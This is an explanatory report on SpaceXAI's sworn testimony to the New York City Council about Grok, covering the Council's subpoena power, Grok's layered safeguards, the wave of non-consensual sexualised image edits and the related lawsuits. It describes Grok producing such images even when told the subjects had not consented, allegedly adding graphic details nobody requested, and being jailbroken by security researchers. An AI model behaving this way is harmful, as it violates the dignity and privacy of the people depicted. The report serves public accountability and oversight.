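# SpaceXAI's testimony to the New York City Council on Grok's safeguards, October 2026

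## Background: SpaceXAI, Grok and the Council's power to question companies

On 16 October 2026 Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a government affairs manager at SpaceXAI, testified under oath before the New York City Council about the safeguards on Grok, the company's chatbot and image generator. SpaceXAI is the artificial intelligence arm of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Its safeguards are the training, filters, account limits, monitoring and rules meant to stop Grok from producing harmful output, such as sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. The company had missed a hearing on 5 October despite a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents. It appeared after the Council said it would go to court. Julie Menin, the Council's Speaker, called the answers totally unsatisfactory, unacceptable and not credible, as Periódico Zócalo reported in *Nueva York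 reprueba respuestas de SpaceX sobre seguridad de su IA* (2026). The episode matters mostly because it shows that a city legislature can get a large AI developer to take questions in public and under oath, even though the city does not license AI models.

### SpaceXAI and Grok

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a separate company. That November it released Grok to paying subscribers of X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk had bought in 2022. xAI acquired X in an all-share deal in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, which gave it ownership of both Grok and X. By late September 2026, when the Council issued its subpoena, the AI business was called SpaceXAI.

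Press reports describe the same company in slightly different ways. Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, describes SpaceXAI as the company formed when SpaceX merged with xAI. Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), which relays reporting by the broadcaster CNBC, describes it as a unit of SpaceX and often calls it "SpaceX".

Grok is a chatbot that answers typed questions. It can also make pictures and short videos from a written description, and alter photographs that users upload. Most of the trouble over non-consensual sexualised images comes from this editing feature, because users can start with an ordinary picture of a real person.

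People use Grok in its own app and website, and on X. In the app, the output goes to the person who asked for it, who may share it. On X, a user can call on Grok in a public conversation, and its reply appears in the thread, where strangers and the people it concerns can see it. The same corporate group runs Grok and X, so it decides both what Grok will draw and what X will leave online.

### The Council, its Speaker and the Committee on Technology

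The Council is New York City's elected legislature. Its 51 members elect a Speaker from among themselves. The Speaker sets the agenda for full Council meetings and is the Council's most powerful member. The members chose Menin on 7 January 2026, according to citymeetings.nyc's record of the session, *Stated Meeting* (2026). Menin told state lawmakers that the Council represents 8.6 million people (New York City Council, 2026).

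The New York City Council does much of its work in committees, each with its own subject. Under the Council's *Rules of the Council* (2023), the Committee on Technology is responsible for technology in the city, the city's information technology department, and the use of technology to spread public information. Its chair is Carmen De La Rosa, who represents Marble Hill, according to The Riverdale Press's *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions,’ De La Rosa on SpaceXAI* (2026). The committee held the hearing on 16 October.

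Menin nonetheless took a leading part. Under the 2023 rules, the Speaker sits on every committee and may question witnesses and make statements, but may not vote. The rules also let Council members question witnesses at hearings of committees they don't belong to. The missed hearing of 5 October had a different format, the Committee of the Whole, in which all 51 members sit together.

### An oversight hearing and a vote on a bill

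The October hearing was an oversight hearing, at which Council members question witnesses to find out how an agency or company behaves, or whether the city needs new legislation. An oversight hearing does not reach a verdict, pass a law or change a company's legal duties. The Council may later write letters, draft bills or call the witness back.

Changing those duties requires a bill. A Council member introduces it, and it is given an "Intro." number, short for Introduction. It then goes to a committee, which can recommend it to the full Council only if a majority of all the committee's members vote in favour. If the full Council passes the bill, the mayor can sign or veto it, and the Council can override a veto with the votes of two thirds of its members.

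The New York City Council's *Press Releases* from November 2026 cover both a bill and a hearing. The Council announced a vote on Intro. 891-A, Menin's bill to stop companies from using personal data to set individualised prices. Menin also announced a hearing on 8 December at which the Council would ask the presidents of ten colleges and universities to testify under oath about protecting students from sexual misconduct. The bill would bind companies once enacted, while at the hearing the Council would only ask the presidents for answers.

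A committee can take testimony and discuss pending bills in the same session, which can make questioning and lawmaking hard to tell apart. Stan reported that the Council planned to do both on 5 October, discussing a set of AI bills alongside the questioning. Discussing a bill with a witness does not bring it closer to becoming law, because members still have to vote on it.

### How a Council subpoena works

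The city charter, which sets up New York City's government, gives the Council the power to summon witnesses. Section 29 lets the Council, as a whole or through a committee, investigate matters within its jurisdiction that concern the city's property, affairs or government, or any of the Council's other powers. It also lets a committee require people to attend, question them under oath, and demand books, accounts, papers and other evidence relevant to the inquiry.

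That text lets a committee call "such persons as it may deem necessary", which does not limit it to city officials and so can include people from a private company. But the subject must relate to the city or to one of the Council's powers. How an AI company trains its model is not obviously a city matter. An inquiry into whether New York needs new AI laws has a stronger legal basis, because the Council has the power to make local laws. In their letter to the company, Menin and the Council's general counsel, Nwamaka Ejebe, described their investigation as assessing whether fast-emerging risks "warrant immediate legislative action to protect New Yorkers", according to Bot Mutiny, which cites CNBC.

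Courts have upheld the Council's subpoena power since the late 1930s. *Herlands v. Surpless* arose when a Council committee investigating the city's administration of poor relief subpoenaed an examiner of accounts in the department of investigation. The trial court held that the Council had the power to issue the subpoena, and two higher courts affirmed. In 1947, the court in *Frank v. Balog* relied on that ruling to read another charter the same way and to approve the procedure for compelling a witness to obey. In the 1930s, New York City's charter gave the power to special committees and mentioned only the property, affairs or government of the city and its counties. The present text also covers standing committees and the Council's other powers. However, *Herlands* concerned a city employee and city spending, which are quite different from an AI company and its chatbot.

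Under the 2023 rules, the Speaker can sign a subpoena alone, but the chair of a standing committee can sign one only after a majority of the committee votes for it. Menin and Ejebe issued the subpoena of 28 September 2026 under the Speaker's power, so it needed no committee vote.

A subpoena can demand testimony, documents, or both. The subpoena to SpaceXAI called for testimony from Musk or another company representative, which let the company choose its witness. Such wording is normal when the target is an organisation, since someone has to speak for it.

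State law allows the chair of a city council committee to swear in witnesses. A sworn witness who intentionally gives false testimony on a point that matters to the inquiry commits perjury, which is a felony in New York. Because the offence depends on what the witness believes, an honest mistake is not perjury, and neither is a truthful "I don't know". An oath therefore does far more to deter lying than to ensure that a witness is well informed, and a company that picks its own witness has some control over how much that witness knows.

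If the recipient ignores a subpoena, the Council cannot punish it directly and has to ask the New York State Supreme Court for enforcement. Despite its name, that is the state's main trial court, not its highest. The recipient can also go to court before the Council does and ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. SpaceXAI might have argued, for instance, that its model is not a city matter or that the demand was too broad.

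Section 2308 of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules sets out what a court can do when someone doesn't comply with a Council subpoena. If the judge finds that the Council had authority to issue the subpoena, the judge must order the recipient to comply. The money at stake at this stage is trivial: up to $50 in costs and a penalty of up to $50, plus any damages the failure to comply caused. The court can also send a sheriff to bring a missing witness before the committee. If a witness appears but refuses without reasonable cause to answer a lawful and relevant question, the court can jail them until they answer. Anyone who defies the judge's order also risks punishment for contempt of court. A company therefore risks little at first by ignoring the subpoena, but much more if it defies a court order.

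None of this lets a judge assess the quality of a witness's answers. The Council can go to court if a witness refuses to speak, but its position is less clear if the reply is vague or badly informed, because it would have to show that the reply amounted to a refusal.

### A power the Council seldom uses

For most of the past two decades, the Council has not used this power to compel live testimony. City & State's *Why can’t the City Council get the NYPD to show up* (2023) reported that several experts on the Council could not recall it subpoenaing anyone to testify since 2005. That year, it summoned an education official over an anti-bullying law passed over Mayor Michael Bloomberg's veto. The administration resisted at first, but the education department then sent someone, and the dispute never reached a judge. The Council had subpoenaed documents somewhat more often, including the police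 department's contract for a robotic dog in 2021.

The Council is reluctant to issue subpoenas because a recipient might fight one and win. Such a ruling can weaken later subpoenas, and the Council may become more hesitant to issue them. A former Council employee made the opposing argument to City & State: "You can’t really lose a power you’re not using."

Menin came into office promising tougher oversight. In January 2026 the law firm Covington's *New York City Council Poised to Reinvigorate Investigative Authorities and Issue Subpoenas* (2026) warned that private companies might receive subpoenas. Eight months into the year Menin had still issued none, according to City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026). The magazine expected corporations to be likelier targets than the mayor's officials. Alex Camarda of Reinvent Albany, which campaigns for open government,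 told it that threatening a subpoena can be more useful than issuing one. Menin's first subpoena went to SpaceXAI, according to *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI* (Tissera, 2026).

No judge had ruled on the matter when SpaceXAI agreed to appear before the Council. The agreement left undecided how far the Council's charter power to question companies extends when an AI developer is willing to contest it.

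Even when a court fully enforces a subpoena, the Council gets only testimony and documents. The Council has no licensing power over AI models, so SpaceXAI did not need its permission to offer Grok to New Yorkers. The Council also cannot use a hearing to suspend the product, order a new filter or fine the company for a poor answer. Under a bill that Menin has proposed, an outside party would have to validate an AI system before a company could sell or use it in New York, Stan reported. The Council would have to pass the bill before it could apply to products like Grok.

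## Grok's published safeguards and its record on sexualised images before the hearing

SpaceXAI had published a lot about Grok's safeguards before it testified to the Council, but little of it concerned pictures of real people. Its main safety document deals with weapons, cyberattacks and AI that people can no longer control. The company's public position on sexualised images came from its usage rules and from short statements it made after the images had caused an international outcry.

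### The safety framework

In a safety framework, an AI developer sets out the dangers it looks for in its models, how it measures them and what it will do about them. The company's first framework, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), came out in February 2025 with a promise of an update within three months, but the update took six. In the meantime, as Fortune (2025) reported, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety testing, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its models' risks.

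The August version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), covered malicious use of Grok and loss of human control over it, and included numerical thresholds. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes one threshold, under which xAI would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. MASK does not test image editing either. At about the same time, xAI published its first model card, a report of test results for a particular model, which AI Lab Watch also found disappointing.

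xAI dated the next version 31 December 2025, when users on X were already asking Grok to undress people. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept the same two categories of risk and still promised quantitative thresholds.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the version in force at the time of the hearing, took effect on 30 June 2026. It covers four risks: a model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; it could help someone carry out cyberattacks; people could lose the ability to direct it or shut it down; and someone could use a highly manipulative model to do large-scale damage.

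This version has no numerical thresholds. xAI promises to release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable" after weighing test results, safety margins and the evidence as a whole. Outsiders cannot check that judgement against a published score, as they could with the old MASK limit, weak though it was.

The framework does not mention sexualised images of real people, because xAI wrote the December version to comply with a California law on frontier AI and took some of the June version's terms from a European code of practice. Those rules mainly address severe, large-scale harm, and developers normally cover abusive images in their usage rules. But xAI allowed itself to add other risks to the framework, and it listed fundamental rights among the things a model can harm. It revised the document more than five months after the image scandal began and added nothing about it.

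Outside reviewers thought the company's safety work was getting worse overall. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received one of three failing grades. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, grades companies on a wide range of safety practices, so the result does not measure Grok's image filters.

### How a request passes through the safeguards

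If a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks Grok to put her in a bikini, several safeguards could block the request, though SpaceXAI has described some of them only in outline.

Some safeguards depend on the user's account. In January 2026 xAI restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers, who have credit card details on file and are in theory easier to identify. X had already introduced age checks in July 2025, using government ID or a facial age estimate. But as PPC Land pointed out, X built those checks to control who sees sensitive material, and they do little to stop Grok from making more of it. Grok also has a "Kids Mode", but Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Grok used sexually violent language even with that mode on.

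The next safeguard is a filter on the request itself. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports a company statement of 23 November 2026, five weeks after the hearing. In it the company, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), said that it screens every prompt with classifiers before Grok makes an image. A classifier is software that sorts material into categories, here allowed and forbidden. The June framework mentions filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and against cyberattacks, but none for images. Perhaps the company was already running image filters and saw no reason to include them in a document about catastrophes, or it may have added them later.

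Grok then reads the request together with its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before anything a user types. xAI described these as high-priority instructions that enforce its basic refusal policy. But lawyers for Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament who is suing the company, allege that the system prompt told Grok there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and that it should "assume good intent", according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). If that is right, the instructions weakened the refusals they were meant to enforce, at least for adults.

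Grok may also refuse a request because of its training. In the June framework, xAI calls such refusals its most basic safeguard and applies them to requests "showing clear intent to engage in criminal or dual-use activity". The bikini request shows no such intent. The user might be editing a picture of herself, or of a friend who finds it funny, and Grok cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it consented. The developer can refuse all edits of this kind, which will annoy some people whose requests are harmless, or it can trust the user, as it would by instructing Grok to assume good intent.

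Classifiers also check any picture Grok makes, according to the November statement. This matters because a harmless-looking prompt can produce a sexual image. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Mindgard got Grok to make pictures of nude women with a simple prompt that didn't ask for sexual content, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

After that, the company can only react, by deleting the picture, acting against the account and notifying the police. Under the June framework it may also cut off the users involved or shut a system down temporarily, but the framework does not commit it to either. US companies report suspected child exploitation to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs. In a lawsuit filed in November, the state of Oregon alleges that xAI had submitted more than 135,000 reports since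 the start of 2025, and that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 because the rest lacked necessary information.

Oregon's complaint cites xAI policies that prohibit the sexual exploitation of children, and X's stated "zero tolerance" for it. The rules on sexual images of adults are less clear. Axios reported that Grok's terms of service warn users that suggestive language or certain features may lead to sexual output, but this warning does not protect the people whose photographs are used.

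### The wave of undressing requests

According to Common Sense Media, people had been using Grok's account on X since the summer of 2025 to make sexually explicit fakes of real people, mostly women and girls. The practice spread very quickly at the end of December. A user only had to tag @grok under someone else's photograph and ask for a change to the clothing or pose.

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, collected 20,000 images that @Grok made between 25 December and 1 January for about 8,500 users. It did not select the images by content, so they give some idea of ordinary use, though AI Forensics warned that the collection was not exhaustive. Its *Flash Report* lists "her", "put", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" among the most common words in users' requests.

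The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that people used Grok to create and post about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The group based its estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had generated. Lawyers and journalists quote this estimate more than any other.

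The method is sound for a total of this size. Three million out of 4.6 million is about 65 per cent, or some 13,000 images in the sample, so chance error in the main estimate is small. The figure for children implies only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction. A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as sexualised and who looks like a child, which a larger sample would not solve. The total counts sexualised images rather than victims, and some images may show people who agreed, people who do not exist, or the same person many times.

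Common Sense Media cites an average of nearly 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" requests an hour by early January. The Center's estimate works out at about 11,400 images an hour. The two figures are of the same order but need not match, because the first is for requests and the second is for finished images.

Reports to the CyberTipline from xAI and X Corp. also rose, from a combined 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January, according to Oregon's complaint. Oregon treats the increase as evidence of weak safeguards. It is consistent with that, but a company also files more reports when it starts looking harder, and the total includes material on X unrelated to Grok. The Center's figures on removal are more damaging. Silverman reported that nearly 30 per cent of the sexualised images of children the Center identified were still publicly accessible in posts on X a week or more later.

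### The restrictions of January 2026

The company's first official response came on 3 January, after nearly a week of complaints. X's safety account said that X removes illegal content and suspends the people responsible, and warned users about legal consequences. It announced no change to Grok, as the headline of Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) put it. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

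On 9 January xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, which shut out the vast majority of users, according to Fortune (2026). Asato's lawyers allege that xAI had weakened earlier filters and then, at about the same time, put Grok's "spicy mode" for sexual content behind a paid subscription.

Governments were not satisfied, and some asked for internal data or threatened to suspend X and Grok, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reported that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the service. On 14 January the company went further, saying it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", and that these applied to all X users, including subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

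That promise covers only the Grok account on X, where replies are public, and only the editing of existing photographs. The company said it would block new images of people in revealing clothing only "where it's illegal", according to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

Reuters tested the new limits in early February. Its reporters prompted Grok in private and told it that the people in the pictures had not consented or could be harmed. Grok still produced sexualised and humiliating images of them, according to Gairola (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*. X and xAI did not address Reuters's detailed questions. The test can't give a failure rate for Grok as a whole, but the usual excuse, that the model has no way of knowing about consent,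 doesn't apply to these results. The problem persisted into the autumn, when Menin told the company's witness that she had made a sexualised image of herself in seconds.

In its November statement, the company said that it had "acted promptly" once bad actors found ways to misuse Grok, and that it keeps adjusting its protections as they change tactics. The first restriction came on 9 January, eleven days after the start of the period that the Center for Countering Digital Hate studied and one day after that period ended. All of the estimated 3 million images therefore came before the restriction. Eleven days seems slow to me for a product that was producing thousands of these images an hour, since its owner could switch the feature off without outside approval.

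### Investigations and lawsuits

On 15 January Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York. She said Grok had altered real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked, and that xAI had failed to take the images down when she asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). In March Baltimore sued xAI, and an Amsterdam court imposed a ban in the Netherlands.

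Regulators were also looking into Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X, and the British and Irish data protection authorities opened inquiries. By June the company also faced scrutiny in Canada, according to the OECD's *Legal and Regulatory Actions Against xAI's Grok for Generating Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). On 20 November Claims Journal still described Grok as under investigation by regulators in several countries.

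American states began to sue SpaceX only after the Council's hearing. Oregon and Virginia filed on 23 November. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes theirs as the first state lawsuits against the company. New Mexico followed on 1 December and named Musk as a defendant. It alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the company ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). These cases are days or weeks old, and their claims remain allegations.

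Oregon's lawsuit is the most relevant to the Council's questions because it is partly about what the company told the public. The state is suing under its consumer protection law and alleges that the companies misrepresented Grok's safety features and hid known risks. It also alleges that Grok lacked standard industry safeguards, such as proper testing before release, filters on prompts and output, and independent third-party evaluation.

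The company's answer is that abusers broke its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". In July xAI had sued a man in the United States whom it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. (It also sued Minnesota over a state law against digital undressing.)

Oregon and the company disagree about whether people got around Grok's safeguards or whether there was little to get around. For ordinary undressing requests, the evidence favours Oregon. "Put her in a bikini" is a plain request, and the Reuters reporters openly told Grok that their subjects had not agreed. The company has a better argument about the most extreme material, where some users may well have worked hard to defeat a filter. The company also says that Grok's protections are "designed to refuse any request to generate explicit images of minors or real people", but this claim is narrower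 than it first appears. A picture of a colleague in a bikini may not count as explicit, although the January restriction was about that kind of picture.

### Jess Asato's case and her testimony to the Council

On 6 January 2026 Asato, a member of Britain's governing Labour Party, criticised the use of AI to undress women in pictures without their consent. About five days later, users began asking Grok for such images of her. Grok turned one of her television interviews into a video showing a group of men assaulting her. According to her court filing, the video included details that no user had requested, such as the men pulling up her clothes.

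Asato lodged a claim against xAI at the High Court in London on 3 June (AFP, *UK MP sues Musk's xAI over fake sexualised images*, 2026). The law firm Slaughter and May believes it to be the first claim of its kind in English law. She is suing for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. She argues that xAI is responsible for how it designed, trained and instructed Grok, and for the images Grok published, whoever typed the request. "Its ability is not an accident, nor misuse," she said of Grok in a statement reported by Quartz (2026).

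Besides damages, she wants the court to order the company to delete every copy of the images and install permanent technical measures that stop Grok from making more or training on her data. The order would go well beyond what the New York City Council can impose. It would also be hard to carry out, since the company would need a reliable way to recognise her in any photograph a user uploads.

The company denies liability in its written defence, dated 29 October, about two weeks after it appeared before the Council. Its lawyers say it removed the images that broke its terms, including a video of Asato being drugged with chloroform before an assault. They argue that reasonable viewers would recognise the images it left up as AI-generated and implausible, so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. On data protection, they say the company "did not determine the content of the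 relevant users' prompts".

The privacy argument works best if the harm lies in deceiving people, but Asato describes a different harm. She said the experience "is like somebody has digitally stripped me without my consent", according to WPXI's *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company*. A viewer can take part in that even if they know the picture is fake. The argument about prompts is weaker if Grok added things nobody had asked for. Claims Journal reported that, according to Asato, the company admits that it rewrote users' requests to add graphic details and published the results from an account it controls, yet "claims it is a neutral bystander". The court has not yet decided the case.

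Asato also took her case to New York. The Spanish news agency EFE, in Calibre800's *NY CONSIDERA ‘INACEPTABLES’ LAS EXPLICACIONES DE SPACEX* (2026), lists her among the witnesses at the Council's session of 5 October. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* is about the hearing of 16 October, but it mentions her directly after describing the earlier session, which fits EFE's date. The 5 October session had 106 speakers over ten hours, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*.

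She told Council members about her legal dispute with SpaceXAI and said that Grok had generated explicit images and videos of her without her consent, BKReader reported. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google testified at the same session, but SpaceXAI did not attend.

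## Devin Kim's account of safety work inside the company

On 16 October the Committee on Technology also heard from Devin Kim, an engineer who had helped to build Grok. Kim joined xAI in April 2024. The company dismissed him in September 2025, and he sued in June 2026. His testimony covers a period of rapid growth about which xAI published little. He left about three months before large numbers of users began using Grok to undress strangers in images, so he has no inside knowledge of how the company handled it.

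According to press coverage, Kim was at the hearing on 16 October, not the larger session on 5 October. BKReader lists him alongside SpaceXAI's witness, and *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) cites a report from the local broadcaster PIX11 on the same day. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reported that the former employees who spoke on 5 October came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

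### Kim's work at xAI

*Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by Kim's lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, gives the fullest account of his career. He worked as a software engineer at Amazon and then at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. At Scale AI, he led a project that helped OpenAI train its systems to detect violent, pornographic and other harmful material.

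xAI had about thirty employees when Kim arrived. He built an internal platform called Starfleet Academy, on which staff collected training data and evaluated models, and by his account thousands of people came to use it. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, one of the company's founders.

Kim says he pressed for more safety work from then on, but he joined the safety team full time only in July 2025, just after Grok had praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". He therefore spent about two of his seventeen months at xAI working only on safety. For most of the rest he built tools for other researchers, which probably gave him a good view of who was working on what. It is less clear how much he knew about the rules for Grok's pictures.

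Kim is now President of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. The organisation announced his appointment on 2 June 2026 in *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). Its executive director, Dan Hendrycks, was xAI's safety adviser while Kim worked there and is the most important potential witness in Kim's lawsuit.

### The dismissal

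In June 2025, according to the complaint, Kim and Hendrycks began to study whether Grok was politically biased and whether it treated racial groups differently. Kim concluded that the way xAI had trained Grok caused it to discriminate. In August he sent a written report to the legal department, and Ba received a copy. On Friday 12 September Kim briefed Musk on the project, and he planned to present it to the company's leadership the following week.

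On the Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him the project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for the dismissal. Ba then had Kim end the call. Later that night, Kim alleges, Hendrycks called to say he had argued with Ba again and that Ba kept changing his reason for the dismissal.

The cancelled presentation was mainly about bias. Journalists tend to conflate it with Kim's warnings about weapons, and Kang wrote that Kim attributed his dismissal to those warnings. Kim relies on both in the lawsuit. But he says he complained about weapons in January and July 2025, whereas he was still reporting on the bias project three days before Ba dismissed him. If Kim was dismissed because of his safety work, the bias project is the more likely reason.

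The timing is suggestive, though Ba did give a reason, and managers sometimes end projects they think are going badly. Hendrycks could help Kim a great deal, because courts often treat shifting explanations as a sign that an employer is hiding its real motive. But Kim and Hendrycks now run the same organisation, so a jury could reasonably treat Hendrycks as an interested witness.

Kim blames Ba much more than Musk. His complaint describes Musk as an owner who expected the company to follow the law and test its models, and Ba as the manager who ignored him. Kim alleges that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests that European rules required, until Musk intervened. On the night of his dismissal, Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back, but Musk did not reply.

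By Kim's account, the owner wanted safety testing and a senior manager obstructed it, which weakens the case that xAI neglected safety on orders from the top. The company is still responsible for what its managers do, and a safeguard is weak if one founder can block it.

### The lawsuit and the company's response

Kim filed the suit on 9 June 2026 in the Superior Court of California in Santa Clara County. The defendants are X.AI Corp., which employed him, and SpaceX, which bought xAI five months after the dismissal and, Kim's lawyers allege, took on its liabilities. He brings five claims:

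- retaliation under section 1102.5(b) of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report suspected violations of law
- retaliation under section 98.6(a) of the same code
- wrongful termination in violation of public policy
- unfair competition, partly on the ground that xAI's conduct hurt competitors that obey the law
- breach of the duty of good faith that California law reads into employment contracts

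He wants a jury trial, compensation and punitive damages.

Under section 1102.5(b), an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that he is reporting a violation, not proof that one took place. A jury could therefore find for Kim without deciding how dangerous or biased Grok was. It could also find against him, even if Grok was badly unsafe, if it concluded that Ba dismissed him for some other reason.

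In the claim about good faith, Kim alleges another motive, that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity in the company from vesting, or becoming his. Lawyers often plead several motives at once, and these two are compatible. But to the extent that xAI fired him to save on shares, his dismissal is not evidence of its attitude to safety.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the suit, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The story also pointed out that Kim had sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market flotation, the largest ever. That may have given him some leverage, but it has no bearing on whether he is right. In October the company's witness told the Council that she did not know of his dismissal. Neither BKReader nor Kang, both writing after the hearing,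 reported any ruling in the case.

### Warnings about weapons

Kim told the Council that he had built systems used to train Grok and had raised concerns that it could help people make bombs and biological weapons, Kang reported. According to the complaint, he took the matter to Hendrycks and Ba in January 2025, and in July he proposed to the head of a research team that xAI test Grok more thoroughly for biological risks and train it to refuse dangerous questions.

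Kim's lawyers cite no document for these warnings, but they name the people who heard them, and those people could confirm or deny this part of his account. The warnings were about what Grok might do, and the complaint doesn't describe anyone using it to build a weapon.

xAI acknowledged the general risk in its published frameworks, so Kim's complaint is about how much effort the company put into addressing it internally. He alleges that Ba resisted adding safeguards to Grok 4, against the advice of Kim and others. xAI released that model without published safety tests, which fits Kim's account but doesn't prove that the company skipped testing, since it could have kept the results private.

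Kim also told the Council that his boss had called AI safety useless and said that "AI will kill us all anyway". The complaint attributes both remarks to Ba, on separate occasions. Kim says Ba made the second remark to him in the autumn of 2024. Ba allegedly called AI safety useless when Kim, Hendrycks and others raised concerns about the model, so other people may have heard him say it.

Ba could have meant the 2024 remark as a grim joke. The decisions Kim attributes to him would be better evidence than anything he said, and company records should show whether he overruled people who asked for safeguards.

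Kang also reported Kim's claim that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features. In the complaint, Kim alleges that Ba opposed safeguards and dodged a legal requirement to test, but he does not describe anyone pressing him personally to bypass a safety feature. For now, his testimony is the only source for that claim.

### Three employees out of 200

According to BKReader, Kim told the Council that only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training during his time there. "Safety training" probably means training the model, for example to refuse dangerous requests, rather than courses for staff.

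The figure can't apply to all of Kim's time at xAI, because the company had only about thirty employees in total when he joined. It must describe a later point, but BKReader doesn't say when. It also doesn't cover the image scandal or the months before the hearing, when the company could have hired more people.

Kim's count also leaves out many of the people who affect what Grok produces. xAI employed "AI tutors", who review a model's answers and give feedback used to train it, and thousands of people collected data on the platform that Kim built. A count of 200 technical employees cannot include most of them. It presumably also excludes lawyers, outside contractors and the moderators who remove posts from X. An engineer who built a filter for image requests might or might not count, depending on how Kim defined safety training. SpaceXAI could accept his number and still truthfully say that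 far more than three people did safety-related work.

Even so, three is very few for this job. xAI later called trained refusals its most basic safeguard. Tutors can't make up for a lack of engineers, because somebody has to decide what the tutors should teach the model and test whether it worked. A small team could still do good work on a narrow problem. Kim's figure shows how little labour the company put into safety training, but Grok's behaviour has to be judged from other evidence, such as the Reuters tests of February 2026.

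Kim is the only source for the figure, and his lawyers did not put it in the complaint. They did allege that from December 2024 he protested about a lack of resources for safety, and that most of the safety team left after his dismissal. If the team was as small as his figure implies, "most" may mean two people. Kim was well placed to know, since he interviewed many of xAI's engineering candidates and several research teams used his tools. SpaceXAI could settle the matter by publishing a dated list of technical posts.

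### "Tasteful nudes"

Kim also told the committee that the company regarded "tasteful nudes" as acceptable. The phrase is translated from "desnudos de buen gusto" in EFE's Spanish report, carried by Calibre800, so his English wording may have differed slightly. EFE does not report when the company took this view, who decided it, or whether anyone wrote it down.

It is also unclear whether Kim meant nude images of invented adults or of real people. A developer might allow the former and still forbid images that undress a real person. That policy would be lawful in most places, and it would not excuse what happened to Jess Asato or Ashley St. Clair. If the company also accepted tasteful nudes of real people who had not agreed to them, the claim would be far more serious, because some of the abuse would have followed from the company's own rules. The company could then hardly blame all of it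 on users who got around those rules.

Other evidence, such as the system prompt that Asato's lawyers describe, makes a permissive attitude to adult nudity plausible. Oregon and Virginia allege in lawsuits filed in November that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). These are also allegations, and they concern how the product worked. They don't show that anyone at xAI used the phrase Kim reported or applied it to real people.

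The complaint does not mention tasteful nudes either. Kim's lawyers call his concerns "remarkably prescient" in light of the image scandal, but that overstates his foresight, because the warnings they list are about weapons and discrimination. He came closest to anticipating the scandal in December 2024, when xAI had just released an image generator and he complained to Hendrycks and Ba that safety lacked resources and support. That was a fair warning about the company's priorities, but the complaint does not record him predicting that people would use Grok to undress strangers.

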